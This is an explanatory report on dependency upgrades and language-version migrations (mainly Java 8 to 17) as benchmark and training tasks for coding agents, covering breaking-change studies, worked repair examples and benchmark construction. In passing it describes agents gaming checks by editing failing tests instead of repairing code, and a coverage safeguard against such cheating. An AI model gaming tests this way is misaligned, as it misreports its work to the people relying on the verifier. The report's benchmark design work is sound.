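# Dependency upgrades and language-version migrations as tasks for coding agents

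## Library versions, language versions and what an upgrade can break

Almost every program relies on code that other people wrote, including its programming language, the standard library and downloaded libraries, and this code keeps changing. A dependency upgrade replaces a downloaded library with a newer version. A language-version migration moves the program to a newer version of its language, for instance from Java 8 to Java 17. Teams do this work to get security fixes, bug fixes and new features, but they also put it off because an upgrade can break a working program. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, reports that projects commonly keep outdated library versions in production.

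Coding agents are language models that can edit a project's files and run commands. They now do both dependency upgrades and language-version migrations, and researchers test and train them on these tasks. How hard a task is and what counts as success depend on what the new version breaks.

### Dependencies and version numbers

Maven, a widely used build tool for Java, reads a file called pom.xml that lists the libraries a project wants. Such a file is a manifest. JavaScript's package manager, npm, uses package.json for the same purpose. One entry in a pom.xml looks like this:

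```xml
<dependency>
  <groupId>javax.servlet</groupId>
  <artifactId>javax.servlet-api</artifactId>
  <version>3.0.1</version>
</dependency>
```

The three inner lines identify one library version in Maven Central, the public store of Java libraries. Maven downloads it, reads its manifest, downloads the libraries listed there, and so on. A library that arrives through another library is a transitive dependency. A project with ten entries in its manifest can easily run code from a hundred libraries. Chen and colleagues found that transitive dependencies are the largest source of breaks that reach users of libraries.

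A manifest can name one exact version of a library or a range of versions. By default, npm accepts newer compatible versions, while Maven projects pin exact ones, as *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) explains. With ranges, two installations of the same project a month apart can contain different code. npm therefore writes a lockfile, which records the exact version of every library it installed, including transitive ones.

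*Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer) defines a convention for indicating compatibility through version numbers of the form major.minor.patch. Developers raise the patch number for compatible bug fixes, the minor number for compatible additions, and the major number for incompatible changes to the library's public interface. If a program uses a feature that first appeared in version 3.1.0 of a library, its manifest can safely allow any version from 3.1.0 up to, but excluding, 4.0.0. Versions that start with 0 carry no promise of compatibility.

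Library authors do not always keep the promise of semantic versioning. In *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017) compared each release with the one before it in a July 2011 snapshot of Maven Central containing 22,205 libraries. They checked whether a program compiled against the old version would still link with the new one, because whether two versions behave alike in every case is undecidable in general. About a third of all releases contained at least one breaking change, meaning a change that makes code written for the old version fail. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Java migrations, cites this figure as one reason migrations are painful.

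The figure should be read with some care. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with a more accurate comparison tool and data up to 2018, and included only libraries used by at least one other project.

| Type of release | Breaking, Raemaekers and colleagues (to 2011) | Breaking, Ochoa and colleagues (to 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9% | 61.8% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 37.9% |
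| Patch | 23.8% | 14.6% |
| All | 30.0% | 22.0% |

In the older data, a minor release was as likely to break something as a major one, which would make version numbers nearly useless as a warning. In the newer data, major releases are more likely to break something, though more than a third of minor releases still contain breaking changes. Ochoa and colleagues also checked 293,817 programs and libraries that used the releases, and found that only 7.9% of them used anything that had broken. Most upgrades therefore need no repair, and anyone who wants upgrade tasks for an agent has to search for the ones that do.

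Both studies leave out changes in behaviour that linking cannot reveal. Such changes made up 1,034 of the 1,519 breaking changes in one study of npm packages that Chen and colleagues cite. The "one third" is therefore probably too high for recent Java releases if one counts only missing or altered interfaces, and too low if one counts everything that can go wrong.

### Three ways for an upgrade to fail

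Oracle, which publishes the main commercial edition of Java, distinguishes source compatibility (code still compiles), binary compatibility (compiled code still links) and behavioural compatibility (code still does the same thing). In practice, someone doing an upgrade needs to know when a failure will show up.

The easiest failure to notice is code that no longer compiles. Ochoa and colleagues give an example from the servlet library in the manifest entry above. Suppose a test uses a fake web request:

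```java
class FakeRequest implements HttpServletRequest {
    public String getMethod() { return "GET"; }
    // ... and every other method that version 3.0.1 lists
}
```

Version 3.1.0 of the library added the method `changeSessionId()` to the `HttpServletRequest` interface. A class must supply every method of an interface it implements, so the compiler now rejects `FakeRequest`. The library's developers had removed nothing and had raised only the minor version number.

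Other code compiles and then fails when it runs. Buckley and Reinhold (2021) give such a case in *JEP 403* (a JEP is a formal proposal for a change to Java):

```java
KeyStore ks = KeyStore.getInstance("jceks");
Field f = ks.getClass().getDeclaredField("keyStoreSpi");
f.setAccessible(true);
```

This code uses reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name at run time, to access a private field in one of Java's own classes. The compiler treats the field name as an ordinary string, so it reports no error. On Java 17, the last line throws an `InaccessibleObjectException`. If no test runs that line, a user will be the first to encounter the failure.

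One library can cause the same sort of delayed failure in another. Chen and colleagues describe a method that changes from returning nothing to returning a string. A program that calls it and ignores the result recompiles without edits. But another library in the same project, compiled against the old version, fails with a `NoSuchMethodError` when it calls the method. The project's team usually cannot recompile that library and has to find a newer release of it.

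In the third kind of failure the code compiles, runs and gives a different answer. Oracle's *Migrating from JDK 8 to Later JDK Releases* has a neat example with dates:

```java
DateFormat f = DateFormat.getDateInstance(DateFormat.MEDIUM, Locale.UK);
System.out.println(f.format(new Date()));
// Java 8: 19-Mar-2024      Java 9: 19 Mar 2024
```

Java 9 switched to a different source of data on how each country writes its dates, which removed the hyphens from some dates without raising an error. Another program that reads these dates and relies on the hyphens may then fail far from the cause. A changed default can also silently alter results. Chen and colleagues mention a change to one default setting in the Python library scikit-learn that moved a model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82. Only a test that checks the actual value catches a change like this, and according to Chen and colleagues, most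 projects lack such tests.

### Why Java 8 to Java 17 is the standard case

*FreshBrew*, whose first author works at Google, and Amazon's *MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both start with Java 8 programs and move them to Java 17 or 21. Java 8 was still by far the most popular version on Maven Central when Ochoa and colleagues studied it, and in August 2026 Oracle (2026) still listed a security baseline for it beside those for Java 11, 17, 21, 25 and 26. Moving from Java 8 to 17 also involves every kind of failure described above.

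Some Java releases remove parts of the JDK (Java Development Kit), which bundles the compiler, the runtime and the standard library. Oracle's *Removed Tools and Components* lists what each release dropped. Java 11 removed nine modules, several of them for XML and web services. Java 14 removed a compression tool and one of the garbage collectors, and Java 15 removed Nashorn, an engine for running JavaScript inside Java programs.

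Other parts of the JDK still exist but are no longer open to outside code by default. Many libraries had come to use these internals, which were never meant for outsiders. Buckley and Reinhold describe how Java's developers restricted access in steps. From Java 9 to 15, old code could still reach the internals by reflection, but this produced a warning. Java 16 blocked access by default but kept a switch to restore it. Java 17 made the switch ineffective, although users can still open single packages with the option `--add-opens`. Buckley and Reinhold point out that an application may fail even if it doesn't use any internals itself, because one of its libraries does. The fix is then a newer version of the library, so the language migration also requires a dependency upgrade.

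An upgrade can also break code by renaming packages. Java's standards for server programs, Java EE, became Jakarta EE, and version 9 of Jakarta EE moved its classes from packages that start with `javax` to packages that start with `jakarta`. According to Spring (2022), which develops the widely used server framework Spring Boot, a project generally cannot mix the two, so its own code and all the libraries it uses with these standards have to move together. Replacing `javax` with `jakarta` everywhere does not work, because packages such as `javax.tools` and `javax.sql.rowset` belong to the JDK and keep their names.

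Libraries often force a language upgrade. Spring Boot 3 raised its minimum from Java 8 to Java 17, as Webb (2022) announced in *Spring Boot 3.0.0-M1 is now available*, and adopted the `jakarta` names in the same release. Free support for the last 2.x version was to end in November 2023, so a team that wants free security fixes for Spring Boot needs Java 17. Java 17 is still the minimum in Spring's *System Requirements* for a 2026 preview of version 4.2. Spring advised moving in stages. Recent 2.x versions run well on Java 17, so a team can upgrade the language first and the framework afterwards.

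### A small migration from first error to repaired build

JAXB (Java Architecture for XML Binding) turns Java objects into XML and back. It came with the JDK from Java 6 onwards. OpenJDK's *JEP 320* (2017) gives the reasons for taking it out: its developers maintained it elsewhere, keeping the JDK's copy in step cost work, and anyone could download it separately. Java 9 marked it for removal and Java 11 removed it. Take a project with this class:

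```java
import javax.xml.bind.JAXBContext;

public class Export {
    static void write(Order order) throws Exception {
        JAXBContext context = JAXBContext.newInstance(Order.class);
        context.createMarshaller().marshal(order, System.out);
    }
}
```

On Java 8 it works, and the project's pom.xml has no entry for JAXB because the JDK supplies the classes. Now a developer installs Java 11, changes the Java version in pom.xml from 8 to 11 and runs `mvn clean verify`, the command that deletes old build output, compiles the project and runs its tests. The compiler stops at the import:

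```
error: package javax.xml.bind does not exist
```

There is nothing to fix in `Export.java`, as the code is right and the build lacks a library. A natural first try is to add the library `jaxb-api` to pom.xml. The project then compiles, and a test that calls `write` fails, because `jaxb-api` holds only the classes that a program refers to in its source. The code that does the conversion is in a separate library. LogicBig (2018), a tutorial site, gives a set that works on Java 11, here in the short form group : library : version:

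```
org.glassfish.jaxb : jaxb-runtime : 2.3.0.1
javax.activation   : activation   : 1.1.1
```

The first entry does the conversion and pulls in `jaxb-api` as a transitive dependency. The second replaces another module that JAXB needs and that Java 11 also removed. With both in pom.xml, the tests pass without changes to any Java file.

The tutorial dates from 2018, before Java 17 closed the JDK's internals, so a project migrating to 17 should use a later 2.3 release of the JAXB runtime. The newest release would not work, because JAXB uses the `jakarta` names from version 3 onwards and the import in `Export.java` would fail again.

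Sometimes a better repair is to stop using the library. OpenJDK notes that some programs used JAXB only for a helper class that encodes data as Base64 text. Java has had its own class for that, `java.util.Base64`, since version 8. For those programs, a one-line edit is cleaner than adding two dependencies, though the tests would pass with either repair.

### Agents, verifiers and rewriting tools

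A coding agent can go through the same steps. The harness, the program that runs the language model, gives the model a task and a set of tools, passes its commands to the tools, and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. In *FreshBrew*, the agent could read and write files, list folders, search the web and run `mvn verify`, for at most 100 steps. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a command line and, in some versions, a collection of notes on migration. In the JAXB example, such an agent would read the compiler error, edit pom.xml, build again, and then work on the second error.

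When the agent stops, a separate program called the verifier checks whether it did the task. In the simplest design, the verifier runs the same Maven command that the agent used to find problems while working, but the verifier's result is final and, in training, determines the reward.

Java developers had automated part of this work before language models. OpenRewrite, the best-known tool, parses the source into a Lossless Semantic Tree, a structured form of the code, and applies recipes to it. A recipe is a hand-written rule for one change, such as replacing a deprecated method with its successor. Developers combine many small recipes into large ones, and May and colleagues used one that moves a project to Java 21. The tool needs no language model and always makes the same edits to the same code. However, it can only fix problems that somebody has foreseen and written a rule for. It also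 has to parse the project first, and in *FreshBrew* it failed to do so for 69 of 228 projects.

### Two tasks with different starting points

Liu and colleagues define a language-version migration with a function *f*(*R*, *L*, *v*), which is true if the repository *R* passes the checks *v* under the language version *L*. The agent starts from a repository *R*<sub>S</sub> for which *f*(*R*<sub>S</sub>, Java 8, *v*) is true and has to produce an *R*<sub>T</sub> for which *f*(*R*<sub>T</sub>, Java 17, *v*) is true. Many different repositories would satisfy this, so there is no single correct answer to compare with. The standard is the original program's behavior, so the tests that passed before the migration should still pass after it.

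A breaking library upgrade leaves the correct behaviour less clear. Someone raises a version number in the manifest, and a project that worked now fails. Often the library's developers intended the new behaviour. Chen and colleagues give the example of a method that used to return an empty value for a missing key and now throws an exception. A repair can catch the exception and keep the old behaviour, or it can adopt the new one, which makes a test that expects the empty value out of date, so the old tests cannot determine which repair is right.

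Suppose a test expects the date "19-Mar-2024" and fails after a move to Java 17. Oracle's remedy is to write the pattern with hyphens into the code, which keeps the output the test expects, so an agent that edits the test instead is cheating. If a reporting library had changed its date format in a new major version, the team might well accept the new format, and correcting the test could be part of the agent's job.

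## Selecting repositories for language-version migration tasks

Migration tasks need repositories that work on the old language version, because a migration can't be judged if the project was already broken. For *FreshBrew*, May and colleagues tried the 30,000 most popular Maven projects on GitHub, and only 6,554 built and passed their tests on Java 8. Many of those already work on Java 17 too, which leaves an agent almost nothing to do. *FreshBrew* and Amazon's *MigrationBench* handle these two problems differently.

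### Finding the last Java 8 version of a project

For *MigrationBench*, Liu and colleagues started from all Java repositories on GitHub. They kept those with a permissive licence (MIT or Apache 2.0) and at least three stars, to leave out the weakest projects. Each project also had to use Maven, and its current code had to pass `mvn clean verify` unmodified on Java 8, 11 or 17. Liu and colleagues reason that a working project probably has a valid path to a newer Java version. This left 16,154 repositories in March 2024. The build requirement excludes abandoned projects that no longer build anywhere, though companies may well need to migrate some of those too.

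The newest state is often useless as a starting point, because the developers may have moved to Java 11 or 17 themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore went back through each repository's commits, the saved states in its history, to find the last one that still worked on Java 8. For an invented project, the search might go like this:

```
Feb 2024   pom.xml names Java 17                      go back
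Jun 2022   pom.xml names Java 11                      go back
Nov 2021   pom.xml names Java 8, a test fails         go back
Aug 2021   pom.xml names Java 8, build passes,
           class files carry the number 52            base commit
```

The base commit is the repository state the agent receives. The compiler writes a major version number into every class file, 52 for Java 8 and 61 for Java 17. A pom.xml can omit the Java version or inherit it from another file, so its text alone does not show which version the compiler targets.

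To save time, Liu and colleagues assumed that a project's Java version only goes up, and while the version was above 8, they checked only commits that changed a pom.xml. They gave up on a repository if they had no valid commit after 15 minutes, which probably excluded some large projects with slow builds. They also ran the search twice and kept only repositories for which both runs found the same commit, because Maven Central limits clients that send too many requests, which could make a build pass in one run and fail in the next. This left 9,934 repositories. Some good ones are surely missing, but Liu and colleagues consider a bad task worse than a lost one.

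Next they removed duplicates by computing a fingerprint of each repository from its file names, Java files and pom.xml files. This removed only 18 repositories, leaving 9,916. The method finds only exact copies, so a copy with one changed line of Java stays in the set.

Finally, Liu and colleagues split the repositories into 5,102 with tests, which form the full set, and 4,814 without, which they set aside for research on writing tests. To count as having tests, a repository needs only one Java file in its test folder or one test that Maven runs. Half of the projects in the full set have two test cases or fewer. The first record in the Hugging Face dataset, *migration bench java full*, is a project called sync2any with 26,320 lines of code, 16 test files and a test count of −2. A negative count means that something went wrong in running the tests or reading their output, which Liu and colleagues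 mostly attribute to the request limits.

Each record gives the repository's name, the base commit, some counts and the licence, but no migrated version.

### Dropping projects that already run on Java 17

May and colleagues also tried building their 6,554 working projects on Java 17. They dropped the nearly three quarters (4,808) that built successfully and kept the 1,746 that did not.

Projects in *MigrationBench* must pass on Java 8, but they need not fail on Java 17. If the proportion that already pass on Java 17 is similar to that in *FreshBrew*, an agent can migrate a large part of the set by changing little more than the version number in pom.xml. The proportion may well differ, since *FreshBrew* draws on more popular repositories. The issue also matters less for maximal migration, *MigrationBench*'s stricter goal, which also requires the latest major versions of the project's dependencies.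 Those upgrades can break a project that ran on Java 17.

Testing on the new version can also miss projects that need migration, because their tests may not cover the code that breaks. For example, *FreshBrew* excludes a project whose only problem is reflection into Java's internals in code that no test runs.

May and colleagues then required tests that execute at least 50% of a project's lines, because their safeguard against cheating compares this share, called coverage, before and after the migration. They could calculate coverage for 1,214 of the 1,746 projects, and only 284 met the threshold. Keeping only projects with permissive licences left 228, less than 1% of the original 30,000. The median project has 194 stars.

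By selecting popular, well-tested public projects, these filters favour libraries, plugins and frameworks over internal company programs such as payroll systems. May and colleagues acknowledge this and add that libraries may be harder to migrate because they more often depend on reflection and on how Java loads classes. Company systems have other difficulties, such as outdated private libraries, modified copies of public ones, and rules about who must approve a change. It is therefore hard to say whether the 228 projects are easier or harder to migrate than a typical company's code.

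*ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) uses enterprise Java applications, but its tasks move an application from one framework to another, so they do not show how hard it would be to migrate the same application from Java 8 to 17.

### Harder repositories and lower scores

Running an agent on 5,102 repositories is expensive, and many of them have the same problems. Liu and colleagues therefore picked 300, partly by statistics and partly by expert judgement. They favoured larger projects with several modules (parts with their own pom.xml).

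| | Full set (5,102) | Selected set (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Modules, average | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Java files, median | 25 | 82 |
| Lines of Java, median | 2,044.5 | 7,351.5 |
| Test files, median | 2 | 1 |
| Test cases, median | 2 | 8.5 |

A repository's number of modules seems to affect migration success more than its lines of code. Liu and colleagues ran their simplest agent, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, on the selected set, and it achieved a maximal migration on 46 of the 300 projects. Those 46 and the remaining 254 both averaged between 22,000 and 24,000 lines of code, but the maximally migrated projects averaged 2.4 modules and the others 7.4. A plausible reason is that modules depend on each other, so upgrading one can break another.

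To see how much the selection changed the results, Liu and colleagues ran one of their stronger agents, with the same model, on both the selected set and a sample of every 18th repository in the full set (283 repositories). The agent achieved maximal migration for 53.33% of the selected set and 72.79% of the sample, and it needed about ten more model calls per repository on the selected set. The 19-percentage-point gap is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

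A small part of the gap may come from the check for maximal migration rather than from the projects. Liu and colleagues look up required versions only for the 240 libraries that occur most often in the selected set. Other repositories in the full set may use libraries that are not on this list, and an agent can leave those at their old versions without penalty.

The same agent and model can look fairly reliable or fail nearly half the time, depending on who chose the repositories. Comparisons between benchmarks are even less reliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash migrated 52.3% of the *FreshBrew* projects to Java 17, close to the earlier 53.33%, but *FreshBrew* does not ask for the latest dependencies and has no projects that already ran on Java 17, so the two figures don't show which model is better at migration.

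### Other languages and build tools

Both Java sets contain only Maven projects because Maven's build file, pom.xml, is a structured list that a script can read and edit. Gradle, the other common Java build tool, uses build files that are themselves programs, and May and colleagues found these too varied for an automatic pipeline.

Amazon has extended its approach to other languages with Poly-MigrationBench, which AWS's *Amazon introduces two benchmark datasets for evaluating AI agents’ ability* describes. It has three parts:

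- 100 projects for the .NET Framework, Microsoft's older Windows platform, which an agent has to move to .NET Core on Linux
- 74 projects for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, to move to Node.js 22
- 83 Python projects to move to Python 3.13

The JavaScript and Python projects are programs for Lambda, Amazon's service for running small pieces of code on demand. Lambda's support for Node.js 20 was due to end in April 2026 and its support for Python 3.10 and 3.11 in June, so the tasks match work that Amazon's customers had to do. The .NET tasks also require moving the programs to a different operating system. AWS describes the selection as similar to that of *MigrationBench* and doesn't mention checking that the projects fail on the new version. Some of the Python projects start from 3.12, only one release behind the target, and at least one of these probably runs on 3.13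 unchanged.

*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) ran each Python project's tests twice, first with the libraries available when its code was written, then with a newer Python and the libraries available on 31 July 2025. Of the projects that passed the first run, 36.8% failed at least one test in the second. That is somewhat above *FreshBrew*'s 27% for Java, though *TimeMachine-bench* changed the libraries as well as the language version. Removing timeouts and failures inside third-party libraries left 1,145 tasks.

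To check that the tasks could be solved, one author went through 196 of them by hand and kept 100 that a person could repair within two hours by editing only Python files. Of these, 64 took less than 15 minutes, and the median repair changes two lines. One task requires replacing a method that the data library pandas had removed. Checking the tasks by hand gives confidence that a failure is the agent's fault, but it also excludes the hardest cases. *MigrationBench* instead selects a set that favours difficult projects, and nobody has confirmed that a maximal migration is possible for every one.

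Two task sets from late 2026 avoid mining. For *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) first chose migrations that a project's maintainers would consider overdue, then looked for a repository where that migration is the whole job. The old technology had to shape the program's design, outside users had to depend on the program's behaviour, and the original had to run so that its output could serve as the reference. The 20 tasks use well-known projects such as the database SQLite, with 6 to 30 hours for each. Most replace a language or framework outright instead of moving to a newer version. Three replace the build tool, including one that switches from Maven to Gradle.

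*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) includes 13 migrations that an agent carries out in stages, each starting from the code it left in the stage before. One takes Arquillian, a Java testing tool, from Maven and Java 6 to Gradle and Java 25 in 13 steps. Others go from Python 2 to 3.14, from C++98 to C++26, and from version 4.0 to 8.1 of the Ruby web framework Rails. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and every step has a reference solution, which shows the step is possible.

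Selecting tasks this carefully leaves few of them. With 13 migrations, solving one more raises the score by almost 8 percentage points. Both sets include migrations to Gradle, but neither has many existing Gradle projects that need a newer Java version.

### Migrating one function at a time

Smaller tasks are cheaper, and they allow comparison with a known right answer. For *JMigBench*, Amin, Fei and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of functions from real projects, one written for Java 8 and its successor for Java 11. They searched repositories with more than 10,000 stars for evidence of such a migration and for names of removed features. The search produced 150 pairs, nearly all from two build tools, Jenkins and Bazel, and many were false matches. For example, the keyword `ORB`, part of an old Java technology called CORBA, matched the word "forbidden". Narrower keywords did not help much,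 because most projects had stopped using the removed features before they moved to Java 11.

Amin and colleagues abandoned the mined pairs and wrote 45 new ones with ChatGPT's help. The Java 8 versions average about ten lines. Some of the pairs are not really migrations. For example, one kind of change replaces `Collections.singletonList` with `List.of`, but the old code would still run unchanged on Java 11. Nothing in the set compiles by itself, so they measured how closely a model's answer resembled the reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1. In September 2025, answers from Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 0.63. The untouched Java 8 functions scored 0.62, so the measure is not much use for telling a model's migration from no migration at all.

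Mining repository histories can produce larger datasets. *CoUpJava* (2025) collects 10,697 samples of upgraded code from 1,379 Java repositories, covering Java 7 to 23.

In *CODEMENV*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) started instead from the release notes of 19 Python and Java packages, where they found 326 changes to functions, such as NumPy's move of `compare_chararrays` into a submodule. They ran the functions to check which versions each one worked in, then had GPT-4 write a short program and three test cases for each change. If the tests still failed to run after three rounds of corrections, they discarded the example. This gave 922 examples, each with one to three incompatible lines. Some require the model to adapt new code to an older version, which is useful for someone stuck on an old system.

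Unlike Amin and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues run the migrated code and compare its output with the original's. But their filter keeps only programs that GPT-4 could write and test, so the set probably leans towards functions that language models can already use.

A task of this size can show whether a model knows that a function has moved or been removed, but it leaves out most of what made the JAXB migration in the previous section difficult. The repair there was in pom.xml, so a benchmark that shows the model only the function `write` could not test for it. Such a task also has no second error that appears only after the first repair, no other library that needs an upgrade, and no caller elsewhere that relies on the old result.

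*When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) uses a larger unit, a whole PHP file. The model gets one attempt, without the rest of the project or any error messages. The study runs the same checks on the original file and the model's version, and it counts changes that the new PHP version requires separately from optional ones. Under that distinction, replacing `singletonList` would be an optional style change, and a model that left it alone would not be penalized for failing to migrate.

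## Mining breaking dependency updates from open-source history

Projects seldom change their language version, but they often upgrade libraries, and GitHub keeps a record of the attempts. Bots start many of these upgrades. The best-known ones, Dependabot and Renovate, look for new releases of a project's libraries and open pull requests that raise the version numbers. Many projects build and test these pull requests automatically. Most upgrades break nothing, so researchers who want upgrade tasks look for pull requests where the build failed or where a person had to finish the bot's upgrade.

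### Updates that break a Maven build

*BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) collects breaking dependency updates from Maven projects. It defines a breaking dependency update as a pair of commits where the build passes at the first and fails at the second, and the only change between them is a new version of one dependency. To find these pairs, Reyes and colleagues searched the pull requests of projects with at least 100 commits, three contributors and ten stars. They kept the pull requests that changed only a dependency's version, on a single line of pom.xml, and failed to build.

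One example comes from biapi, a project that uses the reporting library JasperReports. A bot changed this line:

```diff
-  <version>6.18.1</version>
+  <version>6.19.1</version>
```

After the upgrade, compilation failed with `incompatible types: int cannot be converted to java.lang.Float`. Only the minor version number had changed, so under semantic versioning the upgrade should have been safe.

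The search produced 5,364 candidates, and Reyes and colleagues could reproduce the failure for 628 of them. Some projects did not build even before the update, for instance because their tests needed a database. Other updates had failed in the original builds on Java 8 but broke nothing on Java 11, which they used for every project. They then ran the 628 updates three times on Linux and on Windows, and removed 42 with flaky tests and 15 that failed because of the build configuration. The remaining 571 updates come from 153 projects.

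| What failed | Updates |
|---|---|
| Compilation | 243 |
| Tests | 188 |
| A rule that the project sets for its dependencies | 121 |
| A check against the project's lockfile | 14 |
| The download, because Maven could not find the version | 5 |

Almost a quarter of the failures happen even though the project's own code is still compatible with the library. One project, dropwizard-pac4j, requires all its libraries to agree on the version of any library they share. Upgrading one part of the web server Jetty broke this rule because another library still depended on the older Jetty. The fix belongs in pom.xml. In the 14 lockfile cases, a one-line edit could not have passed because the lockfile also has to change.

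Of the 188 BUMP updates with failing tests, only 60 include a test that ran to completion and found a wrong value. In the others, the program crashed. Reyes and colleagues welcome this because crashes are easier to find and understand, but their selection method probably explains part of it. BUMP includes an update only if the build fails, so it misses a library change that returns a different date without an error, unless a test checks that date.

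Later studies have mostly used BUMP's compilation failures, where the compiler reports the line that needs repair. *Byam* (2025) tested repairs by language models on 103 updates, and Fruntke and Krinke tested them on sets of 65 and 140. In *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026), an agent writes reusable rewriting rules for 157 updates. The success rates are hard to compare because each study used its own subset of BUMP. Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues (2026) drew some of the repositories for *VulnBump*, a benchmark of security upgrades, from BUMP's projects. They also mention an attempt to generate tests that pass before an update and fail after it, which at best succeeded for 30.3% of BUMP's updates, nearly all of them crashes.

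A single project, IDS-Messaging-Services, accounts for 56 of the 571 updates in BUMP, so a tool that handles that project well gains almost ten percentage points. BUMP records broken builds but contains no repairs, and for many updates nobody has shown that the project can work with the new version.

### Upgrades that a person finished

To build DepBench, the benchmark in *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) started from completed upgrades. They searched for merged pull requests that a bot had opened, that changed a manifest or lockfile, and that also contained substantial human changes to code or tests. Those human changes suggest that the bot's edit was not enough, since the maintainers could otherwise have merged it as it was. The search found 4,660 candidates.

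Such a pull request usually mixes several kinds of change, so Luo and colleagues split each one into three patches. The manifest patch contains the new version numbers and the lockfile, the test patch contains changes to tests and their data, and the repair patch contains everything else. They sort the changes mainly by file path, which can misplace some Rust tests because Rust programmers often keep unit tests in the same file as the code.

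Their worked example is js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for web archives. It uses the library glob, which finds files whose names match a pattern. Dependabot raised glob from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3, and a human contributor then added a second commit. Version 10 of glob no longer has a default export, which means that a program cannot import the library as one unnamed object and has to name the functions it wants. The contributor changed two places in `index.js`, the import and the call in the loop that goes through the files:

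```js
// before, for glob 8
import glob from 'glob'
glob.sync(path)

// after, for glob 10
import { globSync } from 'glob'
globSync(path)
```

The test file needed the same change, since it also called `glob.sync` to work out how many files to expect.

### Four-state validation

A merged pull request with human edits may still be a poor task. The human may have fixed an unrelated bug, or the upgrade may have needed no repair. Luo and colleagues therefore run each candidate's install, build and test commands on four combinations of the patches. They write *b* for the project before the pull request, *m* for the manifest patch, *c* for the repair (code) patch and *t* for the test patch. The sign ⊕ means "with this patch applied", and Ω is the result of the run. A candidate becomes a task only if all four results are as follows:

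```
Ω(b)             = pass
Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ t)     = fail
Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ c ⊕ t) = pass
Ω(b ⊕ c ⊕ t)     = fail
```

- Ω(*b*) = pass excludes projects that were already broken before the upgrade, or that do not run in the test environment.
- Ω(*b* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *t*) = fail excludes upgrades that need no repair. The new version and the new tests are in place, and the old code has to fail.
- Ω(*b* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t*) = pass excludes candidates where the developer's repair does not work in the test environment. It also proves that the task has at least one solution.
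- Ω(*b* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t*) = fail excludes pull requests where the new code passes the new tests on the old version of the library. In those, the human edits had nothing to do with the upgrade, or did not depend on it.

For js-wacz the four runs look like this:

| State | glob | `index.js` | Test file | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 8.1.0 | old | old | pass | Version 8 has a default export with `sync` |
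| *b* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *t* | 10.3.3 | old | new | fail | `index.js` imports a default export that is gone |
| *b* ⊕ *m* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t* | 10.3.3 | new | new | pass | Both files import `globSync` |
| *b* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *t* | 8.1.0 | new | new | fail | Version 8 has no `globSync` |

The example also shows why the old tests can't be used to grade the agent. The old test file uses the default import, so it fails on glob 10 even if the agent has repaired `index.js` correctly. The new test file cannot run on glob 8, so an agent that doesn't upgrade glob gets no credit.

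The agent does not have to copy the contributor's solution. Version 10 still has `sync` on its named export `glob`, so changing the import to `import { glob } from 'glob'` and leaving the loop unchanged would also work.

One weakness of the four runs is that Ω gives a single result for the whole test suite. Luo and colleagues mention projects that raise their own version number in the same pull request as the upgrade and have a test that checks this number. If the upgrade also breaks something, all four results come out as required. An agent can then do the upgrade correctly and still fail because nobody told it to change the project's own version. Recording each test's result separately would help find such cases. While curating the tasks, Luo and colleagues also considered whether the tests exercise the upgraded library, which should catch some of them.

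Of the 4,660 candidates, 203 (4.4%) became tasks: 68 for npm or Yarn (JavaScript), 65 for Maven, 40 for Go, 20 for Cargo (Rust's package manager) and 10 for Python. Ten tasks are too few to support conclusions about Python.

### The maintainers' tests as the standard

In DepBench, the agent starts from *b* with an instruction that names the upgrade, and it has to edit the manifest itself. It sees neither the repair nor the held-out tests, which the verifier adds after the agent has finished. In 142 of the 203 tasks, the held-out tests change what an existing test expects or the data it relies on, and in 60 they add new tests. In 47 tasks they change only test data or setup, so they may give weaker evidence that the program behaves correctly.

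When an upgrade leaves open which behaviour is right, the held-out tests check for the one the maintainers chose. For example, the maintainers of the database ArcadeDB upgraded its Gremlin query engine from 3.7.4 to 3.8.0, which throws an exception when one is added to the largest value of the integer type `long`. The old test expected a result, and the maintainers rewrote it to expect the exception. Two agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 added code that kept the old result, and both failed.

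That is a little harsh on the agents. The engine's upgrade guide documents the exception, so they could have learned that the engine's developers intended it. But they could not have known that ArcadeDB's maintainers would pass it on to their users, since another team might have preferred to keep existing queries working.

*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different benchmark that is also called DepBench. It has 95 tasks built from ten well-known major upgrades, such as JUnit 4 to 5 (a Java test library) and Vue 2 to 3 (a JavaScript framework). Yang, Lu and colleagues check that the project fails the relevant tests without the developer's patch and passes them with it. They do not run the patch on the old version, and rely on filtering the pull requests to ensure that the upgrade caused the edits. Well-known migrations have many guides and examples online, so good results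 on them may not carry over to an obscure library. Pasiunaite and colleagues call this set DepRepair to avoid confusion, and in this report "DepBench" always means the set of 203 tasks.

### Migrations with the new version already installed

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) built *BeyondSWE*, a set of 500 tasks of four kinds, one of which, DepMigrate, covers dependency upgrades. They searched for these upgrades by library instead of by bot. They chose 23 widely used packages with large version changes and looked for pull requests that mentioned one of them together with the relevant version numbers. A language model filtered out pull requests that were not real migrations, which left about 7,000. About 1,000 of those ran and gave the same test results in five runs. Four software engineers checked these and kept 178, from 120 repositories.

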